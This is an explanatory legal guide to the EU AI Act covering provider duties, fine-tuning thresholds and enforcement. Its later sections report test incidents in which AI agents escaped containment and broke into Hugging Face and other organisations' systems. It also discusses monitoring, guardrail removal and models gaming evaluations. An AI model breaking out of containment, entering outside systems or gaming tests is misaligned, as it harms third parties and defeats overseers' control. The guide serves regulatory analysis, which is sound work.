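The lab's Annex XII information covers only part of what the bank needs for its own file. The rankings will depend heavily on the bank's instructions and scoring rules, which the lab has never tested. The bank will also have to state the tool's accuracy, which is difficult if it regularly retrains the underlying model. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) points out that a test of one trained version does not show how the next one will perform. It proposes a "recipe card" that states in advance how often training with a given method produces a version that misses the required standard. An auditor could then repeat the training a few times, which takes minutes to hours of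 computing for methods like those in the paper. If versions failed much more often than the card stated, the card would probably be wrong.

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do minor work in sensitive areas, such as a tool that only copies details from CVs into a standard form. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, so it would be hard to use for a tool that evaluates and ranks applicants. A provider that relies on the exemption must still register the system. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission wanted the Omnibus to remove this requirement, but Parliament and the Council kept it in a simplified form.

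If the bank put the tool into service before 2 December 2027, it could put off much of this work until it significantly changed the tool's design. This is because the exemption for older systems also covers tools that companies build for themselves.

### Taking over another company's system

A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system that it did not build. Under Article 25(1), this happens when it:

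- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market or in service;
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The Omnibus postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 25, so the article does not apply to uses such as hiring until December 2027.

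If the bank relabels the Dublin firm's tool as "Frankfurt Talent Match", it becomes the provider even if it changes nothing else. Hacker and Holweg explain that a company that puts its brand on a system presents itself as responsible for the system and lends it the trust people have in the brand. The bank and the firm can divide the work differently by contract, but a bank that only wants its colours on the login page should get advice before adding its logo.

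Article 3(23) defines a **substantial modification** as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If the Dublin firm planned and assessed a yearly update with new CVs, the bank can presumably install that update without becoming a provider. The bank's position would be weaker if it retrained the tool on its own past hiring decisions, because this could introduce bias that the firm never assessed.

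The definition sets no numerical threshold, and even a large change in behaviour does not settle whether a modification is substantial. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a model that recommended urgent care 29.0% of the time before fine-tuning and 10.8% afterwards. The paper treats this drop as evidence of a possible substantial modification, but leaves it to lawyers to decide whether the system needs a new conformity assessment.

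Companies may choose their technical methods to avoid becoming providers. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that a deployer might adapt a system with prompts instead of fine-tuning so that it could argue it had not really changed the system. The effect on the people being assessed could be the same. The deployer's argument would be weaker than it looks, because Article 3(23) refers to any "change to an AI system" and does not require anyone to retrain the model.

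**A new purpose.** A company is most likely to become a provider by accident when its staff start using a general tool for a high-risk purpose. Hacker and Holweg give the example of an HR department that uses ChatGPT for the initial screening of a few candidates. They conclude that the company immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if someone checks the results by hand and the rest of the process uses no AI.

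This is a strict reading. A court might decide that one recruiter's experiment does not change a system's "intended purpose" and that only a more settled practice would. But if the bank told all its recruiters to screen applicants with the chatbot, it would very likely count as a provider after December 2027. It would then need a technical file and a conformity assessment for a product whose inner workings it cannot see. A clear staff rule against screening applicants with the general chatbot would cost far less than meeting those requirements.

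### What the original supplier must hand over

When the bank becomes the provider under Article 25, the original supplier stops being the provider of that system. Under Article 25(2), the supplier must still cooperate closely with the bank and give it the necessary information, technical access and other help the bank can reasonably expect. This help must in particular enable the bank to carry out the conformity assessment. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* adds that the supplier must, where relevant, tell the new provider about known limitations and ways the system fails.

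This should work fairly well for the relabelled hiring tool. The Dublin firm already has a technical file, and the bank needs to adapt it. The firm can still protect its trade secrets, so the two companies may disagree about how much of the file the bank needs.

The bank is in a worse position if it has turned the lab's chatbot into a hiring tool. Under Article 25(2), a supplier owes no documentation if it has clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. A lab can put this in its terms of use, and has every reason to. The bank would then have all the duties of a provider without this right to the lab's help.

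The bank might not be able to rely on Article 53 either, because the Annex XII information is for companies that integrate a model into their own systems, and the bank has only found a new use for a finished product. If it builds the ranking tool on the API instead, it clearly has a right to that information. A bank that wants an AI hiring tool should therefore build or buy one made for that purpose.

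### Putting a new name on a model

Article 25 covers high-risk systems but not models, so it is less clear what happens when a company puts its own name on another developer's model. Hacker and Holweg would apply the branding rule to models by analogy. In their example, an employer called "Prompt Company" offers its staff a system based on GPT-4 under the name "PromptCompany-GPT" and becomes the provider of both the model and the system. They think the company could avoid this by choosing a fantasy name such as "UnicornGPT".

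Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) also says a customer might become a model provider by releasing a modified model under its own name. It bases this on the Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on product law.

The analogy is doubtful because the general definition of a provider requires a company to develop the model or have it developed, and a bank that merely renames GPT-4 has done neither. The Commission also says that a company that modifies a model becomes its provider "only if" the model changes significantly, and renaming a model does not change how it works. Still, a bank loses little by calling its product an "assistant" and acknowledging whose model it uses.

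### Retraining the model

The bank might fine-tune the lab's model, which means training it further on the bank's own data, for example to teach it the bank's products and writing style. A company that trains or otherwise alters another company's model is called a downstream modifier. The Act does not specify when a downstream modifier becomes a model provider.

The recitals only hint that a company that modifies a model can become a model provider. Recital 97 mentions that developers may modify or fine-tune models "into new models", and recital 109 would limit a modifier's duties to the modification. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) combines recital 97 with the general definition of a provider to conclude that modifiers can become model providers, but leaves open how large the change must be.

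Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that the Act could be read as not covering fine-tuning by customers at all. They reject this reading because a company could then fine-tune a systemic-risk model on hate speech, and neither that company nor the original lab would have to assess the much riskier result. They add that only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, currently the main guidance, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

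### The one-third rule in numbers

Take the 70-billion-parameter model from earlier in this reference, which the lab trained on 15 trillion tokens with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the bank fine-tunes all its parameters on one billion tokens, the same formula gives:

**6 × 70 billion parameters × 1 billion tokens = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP**

This is about 0.007% of the original compute. One billion tokens is a lot of text for a bank, enough for a million CVs if each takes up 1,000 tokens.

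The threshold is a third of 6.3 × 10^24, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Each token takes 420 billion operations, so the bank would need 5 trillion tokens, or five billion CVs, to reach it. One billion tokens would take about 240 chip-hours on the chips that the Commission assumes for one of its reference models, at 50% use. At that rate, reaching the threshold would take about 1.2 million chip-hours, or seven weeks on 1,000 chips.

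When a customer retrains all of a dense model, the number of parameters is the same as in the original training, so it cancels out. Under the rule, the customer becomes a provider if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the developer did.

A customer may not know how much compute was used to train the original model, since the model provider has to disclose it only to the authorities. If the customer cannot be expected to know the amount and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant classification threshold, which is 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP for any other GPAI model.

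| Original model | Does the customer know the compute, or can it estimate it? | Threshold for the modification | Tokens needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 trillion |
| 70 billion parameters, 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | No | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 79 billion |
| 405 billion parameters, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, systemic risk | Yes | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 5.2 trillion |
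| 405 billion parameters, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, systemic risk | No | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.4 trillion |

For the smaller model, the threshold is 63 times lower for a customer that cannot estimate the compute used to train it than for one that can. The bank's billion tokens would still be far below the lower threshold, but a company that trained the model on 100 billion tokens of medical or legal text would exceed it. Such a company should ask the lab for the compute figure, or at least for the number of parameters and training tokens, before it starts training.

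The bank may also fine-tune a model without holding a copy. Many labs let customers upload examples through an API, and the lab then trains and hosts the customised version. The Commission decides case by case whether the lab or the customer has modified the model, and says that control over the model's parameters may be an important factor. If the lab keeps the parameters, it has a good chance of remaining the only model provider, however much data the customer uploads.

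### What a modifier has to do above the threshold

A modifier that becomes a model provider has the duties in Article 53, but only for its own changes. If the bank trained the model on 5 trillion tokens, it would have to add information about that training to the existing documentation. Its copyright policy and public summary would need to cover only the new data, not the data the lab had used. A modifier outside the EU would also need an authorised representative.

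The bank could not easily avoid these duties by keeping the model in-house. The Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if that use affects people's rights in the EU, as ranking job applicants does.

The Commission gives two reasons for applying the duties at this point. Authorities and companies that build on the model may need to know how such a large modification has changed it. The modifier has probably also used a lot of data, some of which may belong to other people. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* describes a model provider's duties as manageable, which seems fair for a company that can afford over a million chip-hours.

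### When the original model has systemic risk

If the original model poses systemic risk, a modifier that becomes a provider must also notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties, because the Commission presumes that the new version has high-impact capabilities too. The Commission reasons that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks.

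The Commission limits the documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary to the modification, but does not repeat this limit for the Article 55 duties. This makes practical sense, since nobody can test only the changed part of a model for its ability to help with a cyberattack. A bank subject to these duties would need a safety team like those of the leading labs. Hacker and Holweg advise companies that don't specialise in large models to take steps to avoid falling under Article 55.

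A modifier can also turn an ordinary GPAI model into one with systemic risk. When a developer starts from an existing model, the Commission counts the original compute towards the new model's total. The 70-billion-parameter model is 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP short of the 10^25 threshold, so a modifier would have to train it on about 8.8 trillion more tokens to reach the threshold. That training would use well over a third of the original compute, so the modifier would already be a provider.

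Suppose a developer trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a customer added 1.5 × 10^24. The total would be 1.05 × 10^25, enough to presume systemic risk, but the customer would have used only a sixth of the original compute. According to Hacker and Holweg, the draft guidelines of April 2025 had a second test, which made the modifier a provider if the combined compute crossed 10^25. They supported it because it stopped companies from avoiding the rules by dividing development between them. The final guidelines do not contain this test. The Commission could still find a significant change in systemic risk, but the customer would not have a clear rule to follow.

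### Small modifications with large effects

The Commission deliberately chose a high threshold. It says in its General FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so that the "vast majority" of developers can build on existing models without an excessive burden. In its guidelines, it accepts that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, but expects the number to rise as companies use more compute. The law firm CMS, in *General-purpose AI models*, gives the example of a company that only does modest fine-tuning through an API and remains a system provider, with no duties for the model.

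Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour, which is the rule's weakness. Hacker and Holweg cite research on "emergent misalignment", in which minimal fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly. A developer could also cause harm by using a small dataset full of errors or prejudice. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the most dangerous modifications, those that remove a model's safety guardrails, take negligible compute and fall below any compute threshold. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, another legal analysis, lists fine-tuning among the areas where the Act's scope may create loopholes.

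The problem can spread when companies share their modified models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examined publicly available fine-tuned versions of two small models, including some whose makers had deliberately removed the model's refusals. It warns that organisations may reuse such versions without repeating the original safety training or knowing exactly how the supplier made them. If the Dublin firm downloaded one for its hiring tool, there might be no Annex XII document describing the changes.

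The threshold also depends on how much data the original developer used to train the model. One of the Commission's reference models has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens. A customer could train it on almost 12 trillion more before reaching the threshold, over twice as many as for the 70-billion-parameter model. The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat models of different sizes equally. It does so, but it also allows customers more training if their supplier used more data.

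### Alternatives to counting compute

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold and add a "consequence scan", a structured check of what could go wrong. Anyone who modified a model would become a provider if they crossed the threshold or the scan found major risks. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass the scan, but hate speech would not. They would also apply the scan to RAG, where documents from a nuclear regulator might raise concern but an ordinary company archive would not.

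Their criticism addressed the draft guidelines, but it still applies because the final version has the same one-third figure. Their test would catch more of the dangerous cases. However, it would also require every company that fine-tunes a model to judge the risks itself, and the company's legal status would depend on that judgement, even though careless companies would be the least likely to find any risks.

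Regulators could instead measure the change in behaviour. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, propose testing the original and modified models in four broad areas of ability and adding up the differences:

**distance = sum of |original level − modified level| over all areas**

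If a model gained one level in two areas and stayed the same in the others, the distance would be 2. The paper also discusses comparing the two models' answers question by question, which would reveal narrower changes but depend more on the choice of questions. It favors the broader comparison because GPAI models are by definition useful for many tasks.

Pacchiardi and colleagues do not propose a threshold because they regard setting one as a policy decision. Their preferred measure would also miss some of the most worrying modifications, since a model that has lost its guardrails may be as capable as before but more likely to help with a crime. They acknowledge this and suggest also measuring the model's tendencies, but leave that for future work.

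Another approach would make the original developer responsible for limiting what customers can do. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes options such as requiring labs to block fine-tuning that would weaken safeguards, or to revoke access for customers that break the rules. This could work for fine-tuning through an API, where the lab runs the training, but not for models that anyone can download.

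The Commission's rule is easier to defend for ordinary GPAI models than for those with systemic risk. If the bank became the provider of an ordinary model after a small modification, it would have to write some documentation and publish a summary of its data. This would do little to stop a biased hiring tool, which the high-risk rules already address. The provider of a systemic-risk model must also assess its safety, and a company that removes the model's guardrails with little compute avoids this important duty.

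The Commission has some room to deal with such cases because the legal test is still whether the model has changed significantly, and the one-third figure is only indicative. But its public explanations have weakened this position. Its FAQ describes the exceptional circumstances as "specifically" those above one third, and a spokesperson gave the same account to The Stack in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. A company below the threshold could therefore reasonably complain if the Commission later treated it as a provider.

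### Who answers for smaller changes

Orrick notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must document a modification that falls below the threshold, and that this seems to leave responsibility with the original lab. The lab may not know that a customer has changed the model, and the Act doesn't require the customer to tell the lab.

The Commission does not say whether repeated rounds of training count together toward the one-third threshold. A customer might train a model on half a trillion tokens every few months without coming close to the threshold in any single round. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total in case the rounds do add up. Pacchiardi and colleagues' distance measure would handle repeated changes better, since successive changes in the same direction add up to a greater distance.

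Labs can fill some of these gaps by contract. Orrick recommends that they require customers to report modifications, supply documentation, allow audits, and cover any fines that result from the customer's breach. The bank should expect such terms if it wants to fine-tune a commercial model, and should check whether it can provide the required records. Developers of open-source models have less freedom to set terms, because restricting who may modify a model, or how, could disqualify them from the open-source exemption.

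## Who enforces the duties, and what enforcement has shown so far

A company's role under the Act also determines who supervises it. The European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises model providers wherever in the EU they sell. National authorities supervise most system providers and deployers. For the hiring tool, the AI Office checks whether the lab meets its duties for the model. Irish or German authorities can check the Dublin firm's tool, and German authorities can check how the bank uses it.

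| | Model providers | Most system providers and deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | AI Office | National market surveillance authorities |
| What it can demand | Documents, answers and access to the model | Documents, data and, under strict conditions, a high-risk system's source code |
| Strongest order | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Restrict, withdraw or recall the system |
| Highest fine for banned practices | Not applicable to models | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
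| Highest fine for most other duties | €15 million or 3% | €15 million or 3% |
| Highest fine for misleading the authority | €15 million or 3% | €7.5 million or 1% |

Market surveillance authorities check whether products on sale meet EU rules. The Act lets financial supervisors do this for AI directly connected with financial services. The Frankfurt bank might therefore deal with its usual supervisor about credit scoring and with a different authority about the hiring tool.

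### What the fines could amount to

The maximum fine for a large model provider is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The Commission could fine a lab with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to model providers with a turnover below €500 million.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a model provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, fails to answer a formal request, gives misleading information, refuses access to its model or ignores an order. The Commission can therefore fine a provider that has fully documented its model but refuses to show the documents.

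Suppose the bank has a turnover of €10 billion. If it runs the banned software that infers its call-centre staff's emotions from their voices, the maximum fine is 7% of turnover, or €700 million. If it only fails to label a deepfake, the maximum is 3%, or €300 million. Member states set the detailed rules on penalties within these limits, and the actual fine has to be proportionate.

For small and medium-sized companies on the national track, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. If the Dublin firm had a turnover of €20 million, it would risk at most €600,000 for breaking the ordinary high-risk rules. Article 101 has no such rule for small model providers. A start-up with the same turnover that released its own GPAI model would in theory face a maximum fine of €15 million, three-quarters of its annual turnover, and would have to rely on proportionality for a lower one.

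The bank's maximum fine for reading its employees' emotions is also a larger share of turnover than the lab's maximum fine for failing to assess whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. However, an order to withdraw its newest model from the EU could cost a leading lab more than a fine.

### AI systems that the AI Office supervises

The AI Office also supervises some AI systems. The original Act gave it powers over systems built on a GPAI model when the same provider developed both. The Omnibus amended Article 75 to make the AI Office the sole supervisor of most of these systems, and added AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The Commission already supervises those services under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

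ChatGPT meets both conditions. OpenAI develops the chatbot and its underlying models, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The Dublin firm's hiring tool meets neither condition, so national authorities still supervise it. If the lab built a competing hiring tool on its own model, the AI Office would normally supervise it, so two similar products would have different regulators.

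National authorities remain responsible for overseeing AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, and in some sensitive areas, including law enforcement, border control, the courts and financial institutions.

With one supervisor for both model and system, a lab doesn't have to explain the same technology to 27 countries, but more than one team still regulates ChatGPT. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, regards the DSA as the main law for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, but thinks the AI Act is still needed for the model. Böswald recommends that the Commission's DSA team and the AI Office connect their risk assessments.

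### From a question to a recall

The Commission usually begins by asking the developer for information, either by sending a formal request straight away or by holding a "structured dialogue" first. Companies are legally required to answer, and if one doesn't, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission may also interview a company's staff during an investigation.

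If the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do this to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the scientific panel. It must consult the AI Board before an evaluation.

Article 93 then allows the Commission to require the developer to comply with its documentation and copyright duties, to reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding and take no further action.

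The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the enforcement powers began. The Commission needs to open formal proceedings only when it is considering a fine. It can request information, test a model and order changes without them, so a company may have faced these measures even if no formal case has been opened against it.

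In urgent cases, the Commission can impose interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do so only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a breach appears likely on first examination. These measures could stop a dangerous release much faster than a fine could, but evidence of a breach may be difficult to find before release if the Act does not yet apply to the model.

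### How deeply the Commission can examine a model

The implementing regulation lets the Commission test a model through the API that customers use and request its source code, its weights (parameters) and access to the infrastructure it runs on. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the system's internal state during a conversation, and its access can extend to everything the developer's employees can access.

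In each decision, the Commission must specify the means of access, the conditions and the deadline. The access it requests must suit the purpose of the evaluation. Testing whether a chatbot refuses dangerous questions might need only the API, while testing whether filters are hiding a dangerous ability would need a version of the model without the filters. The developer may not impose technical limits that materially interfere with the evaluation. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, so a developer could not comply by offering a connection too slow to run thousands of tests.

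The Commission can require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. A developer that could read the test questions might train its model to pass them, and the result would no longer show how the model behaves outside the test.

The Commission can have outside experts carry out the evaluation, either by choosing them from a standing list or by appointing members of the scientific panel directly. When it assesses an expert's independence, it looks at shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and at contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could rule out some of the most experienced testing organisations, because the leading labs are their natural customers. A developer can submit a reasoned objection to an expert, but the objection ends the appointment only if it convinces the Commission "manifestly and unequivocally".

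### Rights of defence and time limits

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to submit a written response of up to 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence. It can ask for more time if it gives good reasons before the deadline. Three weeks is short for a dispute about how a model behaved in thousands of tests, so a lab under investigation would be wise to start preparing its defence while it is still answering the Commission's questions.

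The developer can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It gets the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the rest of the file without redactions, but they are not allowed to tell the developer what is in it. Neither the developer nor these experts can see internal documents of the Commission and national authorities. These limits matter because the file may contain a rival's technical documents or evidence from a customer.

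The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, up to an overall limit of ten. For example, if a lab's breach ended on 1 September 2026 and the Commission sent a request about it in March 2027, the Commission would have until March 2032. Further steps could extend this to September 2036, or longer if the case was before the Court of Justice. The Commission then has another five years to collect the fine, and that period can also restart.

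### The first requests

The AI Office's letters of 24 August 2026 were each titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. He takes the letters to mean that the Office now expects providers to have classified their models, prepared their documents, appointed a representative where necessary, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply.

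Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission's safety questions asked how labs prevent people "or AI" from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators receive, what labs do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they watch for misuse after release. In October, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

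The copyright questions went to a wider group, but reports differ on the numbers. Euractiv reports that the AI Office sent copyright questions to more than 30 companies, separately from the safety questions. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), based on news agency reports, gives more than 30 as the total for requests on both subjects. Euractiv's account is probably the better one because it is more specific and comes from an interview with Virkkunen in the week of the requests. The Commission has not published how many developers received the safety questions.

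According to Inside IT, Virkkunen also said in October that several Chinese companies had received binding requests, but did not name them. For developers that have neither signed the Code nor published a training-data summary, such a request may be the first sign that the AI Office considers them subject to the Act.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

The best-known requests concern the summer's test incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models entered the systems of three other organisations. Both companies disclosed them in July, shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

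Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act. The notification suggests that OpenAI did not want to rely entirely on the argument that the Act doesn't cover tests. However, an incident report under the Code is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Both companies also gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to the Euronews investigation that Constantin summarises. The date of the requests is uncertain. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, puts them in October, and Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, gives 14 October, the day Virkkunen spoke about them at a summit in Dublin. But Inside IT reported on 12 October that Virkkunen had named both companies, and the Dublin speech covered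 the same topics as the August letters. The simplest explanation is that both labs received their first request in August and the public learned their names in October.

The Commission asked a second round of questions in November. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk. That question goes beyond the summer's events, since monitoring is one of the main safeguards labs use after release.

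At a press briefing on 25 November, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that each company had received two requests and answered both, the second only the day before. He would not disclose the number of incidents (黃, 2026, *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*).

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both labs. People familiar with the matter said it could open them in December, or the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies", according to Stanciuc. The Commission has not found either company in breach or imposed a fine. If it opens proceedings, it must still send preliminary findings and hear the companies before it can fine them.

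### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

The companies' best defence is probably Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market. 黃 reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing. The Act's definitions of a model provider and a GPAI model support this, since both depend on whether a model has reached the market.

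Commission officials have suggested ways the Act could apply despite the exemption. One unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. On this view, the Act covers the Hugging Face break-in because Hugging Face has customers in the EU.

This reading is hard to reconcile with the text, although it is appealing because a break-in by a prototype does its victims just as much harm. A developer whose agent breaks into a company's servers has not thereby supplied a model to anyone, let alone commercially. The rule about output used in the EU does not help the Commission either, because it covers only AI systems, not models.

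Article 2(8) also has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which remains subject to the Act. This exception fits the escaped agents poorly, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory. The agents were operating in the real world, but nobody intended them to attack Hugging Face.

The Commission has a stronger argument if it focuses on what the labs did before the escape. It expects developers to assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of the large pre-training run, so the breach would be failing to foresee that an agent might escape, or failing to contain it properly. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources similarly described the possible case as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

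Recital 114 of the Act supports this reading, as it calls for providers to evaluate models before first placing them on the market and to take measures "along the entire model's lifecycle". These duties would achieve little if a developer could ignore every risk until release.

A lab could reply that evaluation before release is a condition for selling a model lawfully, so it doesn't apply to a model the lab never sells. This reply would be strongest for a model that stays inside the lab, such as OpenAI's internal research model in the Hugging Face break-in.

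For other models, the answer may depend on dates and technical details that the labs have not fully published. Faisal reports that the Anthropic incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased test model. If either named model was already on the EU market during the tests, Anthropic could not call those tests pre-release. Even an unreleased version could count as on the market if it came from the same large pre-training run as a product customers can buy.

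Timing is another problem for the Commission, because the article on fines began to apply only on 2 August 2026, after the break-ins. A lab could reasonably object to a fine for a breach that ended in July. The Commission would have a stronger case if it showed that a fault continued into August, for instance because the lab was still using the same inadequate risk assessment.

There are also policy arguments on both sides. Developers need to run dangerous tests to learn what a model can do, and if every failed experiment could lead to a fine, they might test less or record less. But leading labs now use powerful models internally before offering them to customers. If the exemption covered everything in that period, the EU's rules would begin to apply only after some of the most serious risks had arisen.

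If the Commission opens a case, it will have to name the article it thinks the labs broke, which should show which argument it trusts most. If its decision rests on continuous risk assessment, every developer of systemic-risk models would need to show that its controls worked during development. A decision based on effects in the EU would matter mainly after a model escaped.

### Staff and political support

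The AI Office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. On 31 July, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the Office was gaining 38 people to monitor AI companies. The New York Times, as summarised by Uuk, counted about 40 people in the AI safety unit in late September. These groups may overlap, so adding the figures could count some people twice.

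These officials supervise developers that can assign many more engineers and lawyers to a dispute. In an open letter, eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission to increase enforcement staff to 160 by 2030. AI Founders, which reports the letter in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), expects enforcement to be selective and to depend mostly on complaints until the team grows. The first requests partly fit this prediction. The AI Office wrote to dozens of companies about copyright, where a missing document is easy to spot, but the only companies it has publicly pursued over safety had already disclosed their own incidents.

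Outside experts can add capacity, and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. But its staff still have to decide what to test and whether the results prove a breach. Doing this for several labs at once would be hard, with each releasing new models every few months.

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, also criticized enforcement. He said it was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast-moving technology. The New York Times attributed slow implementation to worries about competitiveness as well as shortages of staff and money. In their open letter in November, The Future Society and others asked EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, where needed, fines or removal from the market.

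The Commission has some reason to be cautious. It had held its powers for only four months when Bloomberg reported on the planned proceedings, and a badly prepared first case could lead to a court judgment that narrows the Act for years. Two rounds of questions are a sensible way to establish what happened. But the companies being questioned keep releasing new models, so a correct decision that takes several years may concern models that nobody uses any more.

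### Delays in the member states

National enforcement is further behind. Many member states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for designating their authorities. Germany's cabinet approved a draft law only in February 2026. It would give the main role to the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecoms and energy.

Because of the Omnibus, national authorities cannot yet enforce most of the duties for tools such as the Dublin firm's. For now they can act on banned practices, transparency and AI literacy. According to Uuk, member states compared their experience of market surveillance and banned practices at the AI Board's meeting on 18 November. Such exchanges should help keep the 27 countries from interpreting the same rule differently.

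Progress differs between countries. AI Founders, a Czech publication, ranks Czechia among the most advanced in its region. A company that sells a tool in several countries can't rely on a slow start at home for protection, because authorities in the other countries can act against products on their own markets.

The Commission is also still preparing some documents that authorities and deployers will need. In November, it published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment. Uuk reports that feedback is open until 15 January 2027. National authorities will need enough staff to read the results that deployers send them.

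### How customers can complain

A downstream provider that thinks a lab is breaking the model rules can complain to the AI Office under Article 89. If the lab refused to give the Dublin firm the Annex XII information, the firm could complain through the Office's dedicated channel. The firm would have to give the lab's point of contact, describe the facts, identify the provisions it thinks the lab has broken and explain why. Copies of unanswered requests would be useful evidence, especially if the lab signed the Code and missed the Code's 14-day deadline.

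A complaint does not oblige the Commission to open a case. If the Commission opens proceedings because of a complaint, it must let the complainant give its views before closing them without a decision against the lab. The implementing regulation gives the complainant no vote and no general right to see the file. If the Dublin firm sends documents voluntarily, it accepts that the Commission may give the lab access to them under the rules on the file, so it should mark its business secrets from the start.

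A small firm may hesitate to complain about an AI lab whose model it depends on. The lab will probably work out who complained from the details of the dispute, even if the firm's name is removed. A contractual right to the information, with a deadline, could be quicker and less damaging to the relationship than a complaint.

As a deployer, the bank cannot use this channel, but it can complain to a national authority about the tool or its provider. Article 85 gives that right to anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the Act. People outside the supply chain can also alert the AI Office through the compliance tool that ABC News describes, and employees of AI companies have a separate, confidential whistleblower channel. Whistleblowers may be particularly valuable in disputes about a lab's internal tests, since customers never see those tests and the AI Office otherwise has to rely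 largely on the lab's own account.
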